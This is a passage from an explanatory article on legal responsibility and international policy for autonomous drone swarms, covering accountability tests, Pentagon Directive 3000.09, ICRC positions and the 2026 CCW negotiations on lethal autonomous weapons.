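Burri thinks a conscientious commander can avoid the problem by using such weapons only where they can reliably recognize when killing is permissible, and that a commander who uses them elsewhere is responsible for the result. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that the commander has to know enough to tell where the weapons are reliable. They use philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's test, under which a commander controls an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would follow from the order and would not occur without it. A swarm that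 divided its targets well in an empty desert may not do so in a valley full of refugees, and a commander with poor information can't be confident that the two situations are relevantly similar. Requiring the state to pay for all damage would compensate victims but not punish anyone for a crime.

A fairer approach is to hold each person responsible for what they could foresee and change. The operator would answer for the three targets there was time to examine. Whoever approved a 60-second notice for 20 targets would answer for leaving the other 17 unexamined, and the engineers would answer for what they said their tests had shown. Investigators could assign responsibility this way only if someone recorded before launch who set the boundary, the target description and the notice period. Even then, a court might find that nobody had the intent or knowledge that a war crime requires.

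### Law and policy in December 2026

No treaty regulates autonomous weapons as a class. The general law of armed conflict applies to them, so attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, must not cause excessive civilian harm, and must take all feasible precautions. The ICRC adds that these precautions may require choosing a slower weapon if a swarm strikes too fast for anyone to intervene and the slower weapon would reduce civilian harm.

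The Pentagon issued its policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. Both versions call for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard doesn't specify when the judgment must take place or how many weapons one person may supervise, so it doesn't by itself rule out any of the four attachment points.

The 2012 version was stricter in its details. As Amoroso and Tamburrini describe it, weapons that selected targets autonomously could apply only nonlethal, non-kinetic force, and only to objects. Weapons under human supervision could also defend occupied bases and vehicles against very fast or massed attacks, but could not select people as targets. The 100 drones attacking tanks would have fit neither category, although senior officials could override the policy.

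The ICRC takes the most specific position on swarms. It argues that if a swarm's behavior is emergent, a commander can predict its effects only as probabilities, and can hardly direct or limit them as the law requires. It concludes that such weapons, when based on machine learning, would probably be indiscriminate by nature and therefore already illegal. The implications for a swarm with fixed, well-tested rules are less clear. Fixed rules can also produce surprises, as with the fish that formed either a ring or a flock, but engineers can at least test the same rules that the drones will use.

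The ICRC also wants a new treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to require that users be able to supervise and deactivate the rest. Weapons that don't allow this would need a way to destroy or disable themselves. For a swarm, permission that expires could do this, although it is vulnerable to jamming.

Governments have discussed such rules for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. An early question was what counts as one weapon. A draft definition in the *Rolling text* (2025) of the convention's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, covers an integrated combination of "one or more weapons", so a whole swarm could count as a single system. A duty to be able to deactivate the system would then presumably extend to every drone in it, including any that misses the stop order.

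A later draft included both that ability and an assurance that only a human can change the system's targets and mission parameters. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged governments to keep both. The assurance would let drones divide a fixed list of tanks among themselves, but apparently not add a truck to it. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported the July draft as a basis for negotiations, but criticized it for leaving out the ban on targeting people and the restriction to objects that are military by nature.

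The experts adopted their final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair said the report requires control and human judgment, and that people must be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. The requirement for understanding would be hard to meet with an emergent swarm. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought last-minute changes and that the final text left out important paragraphs.

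Governments already read the report differently. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey said the references to control and judgment create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control at every phase. On Turkey's reading, limits set before launch could be enough.

The convention's review conference ended on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two that morning, the proposal still called on governments to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

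The experts have 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 of the convention's 128 parties as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one, but under the consensus rule a single objection can still block it.
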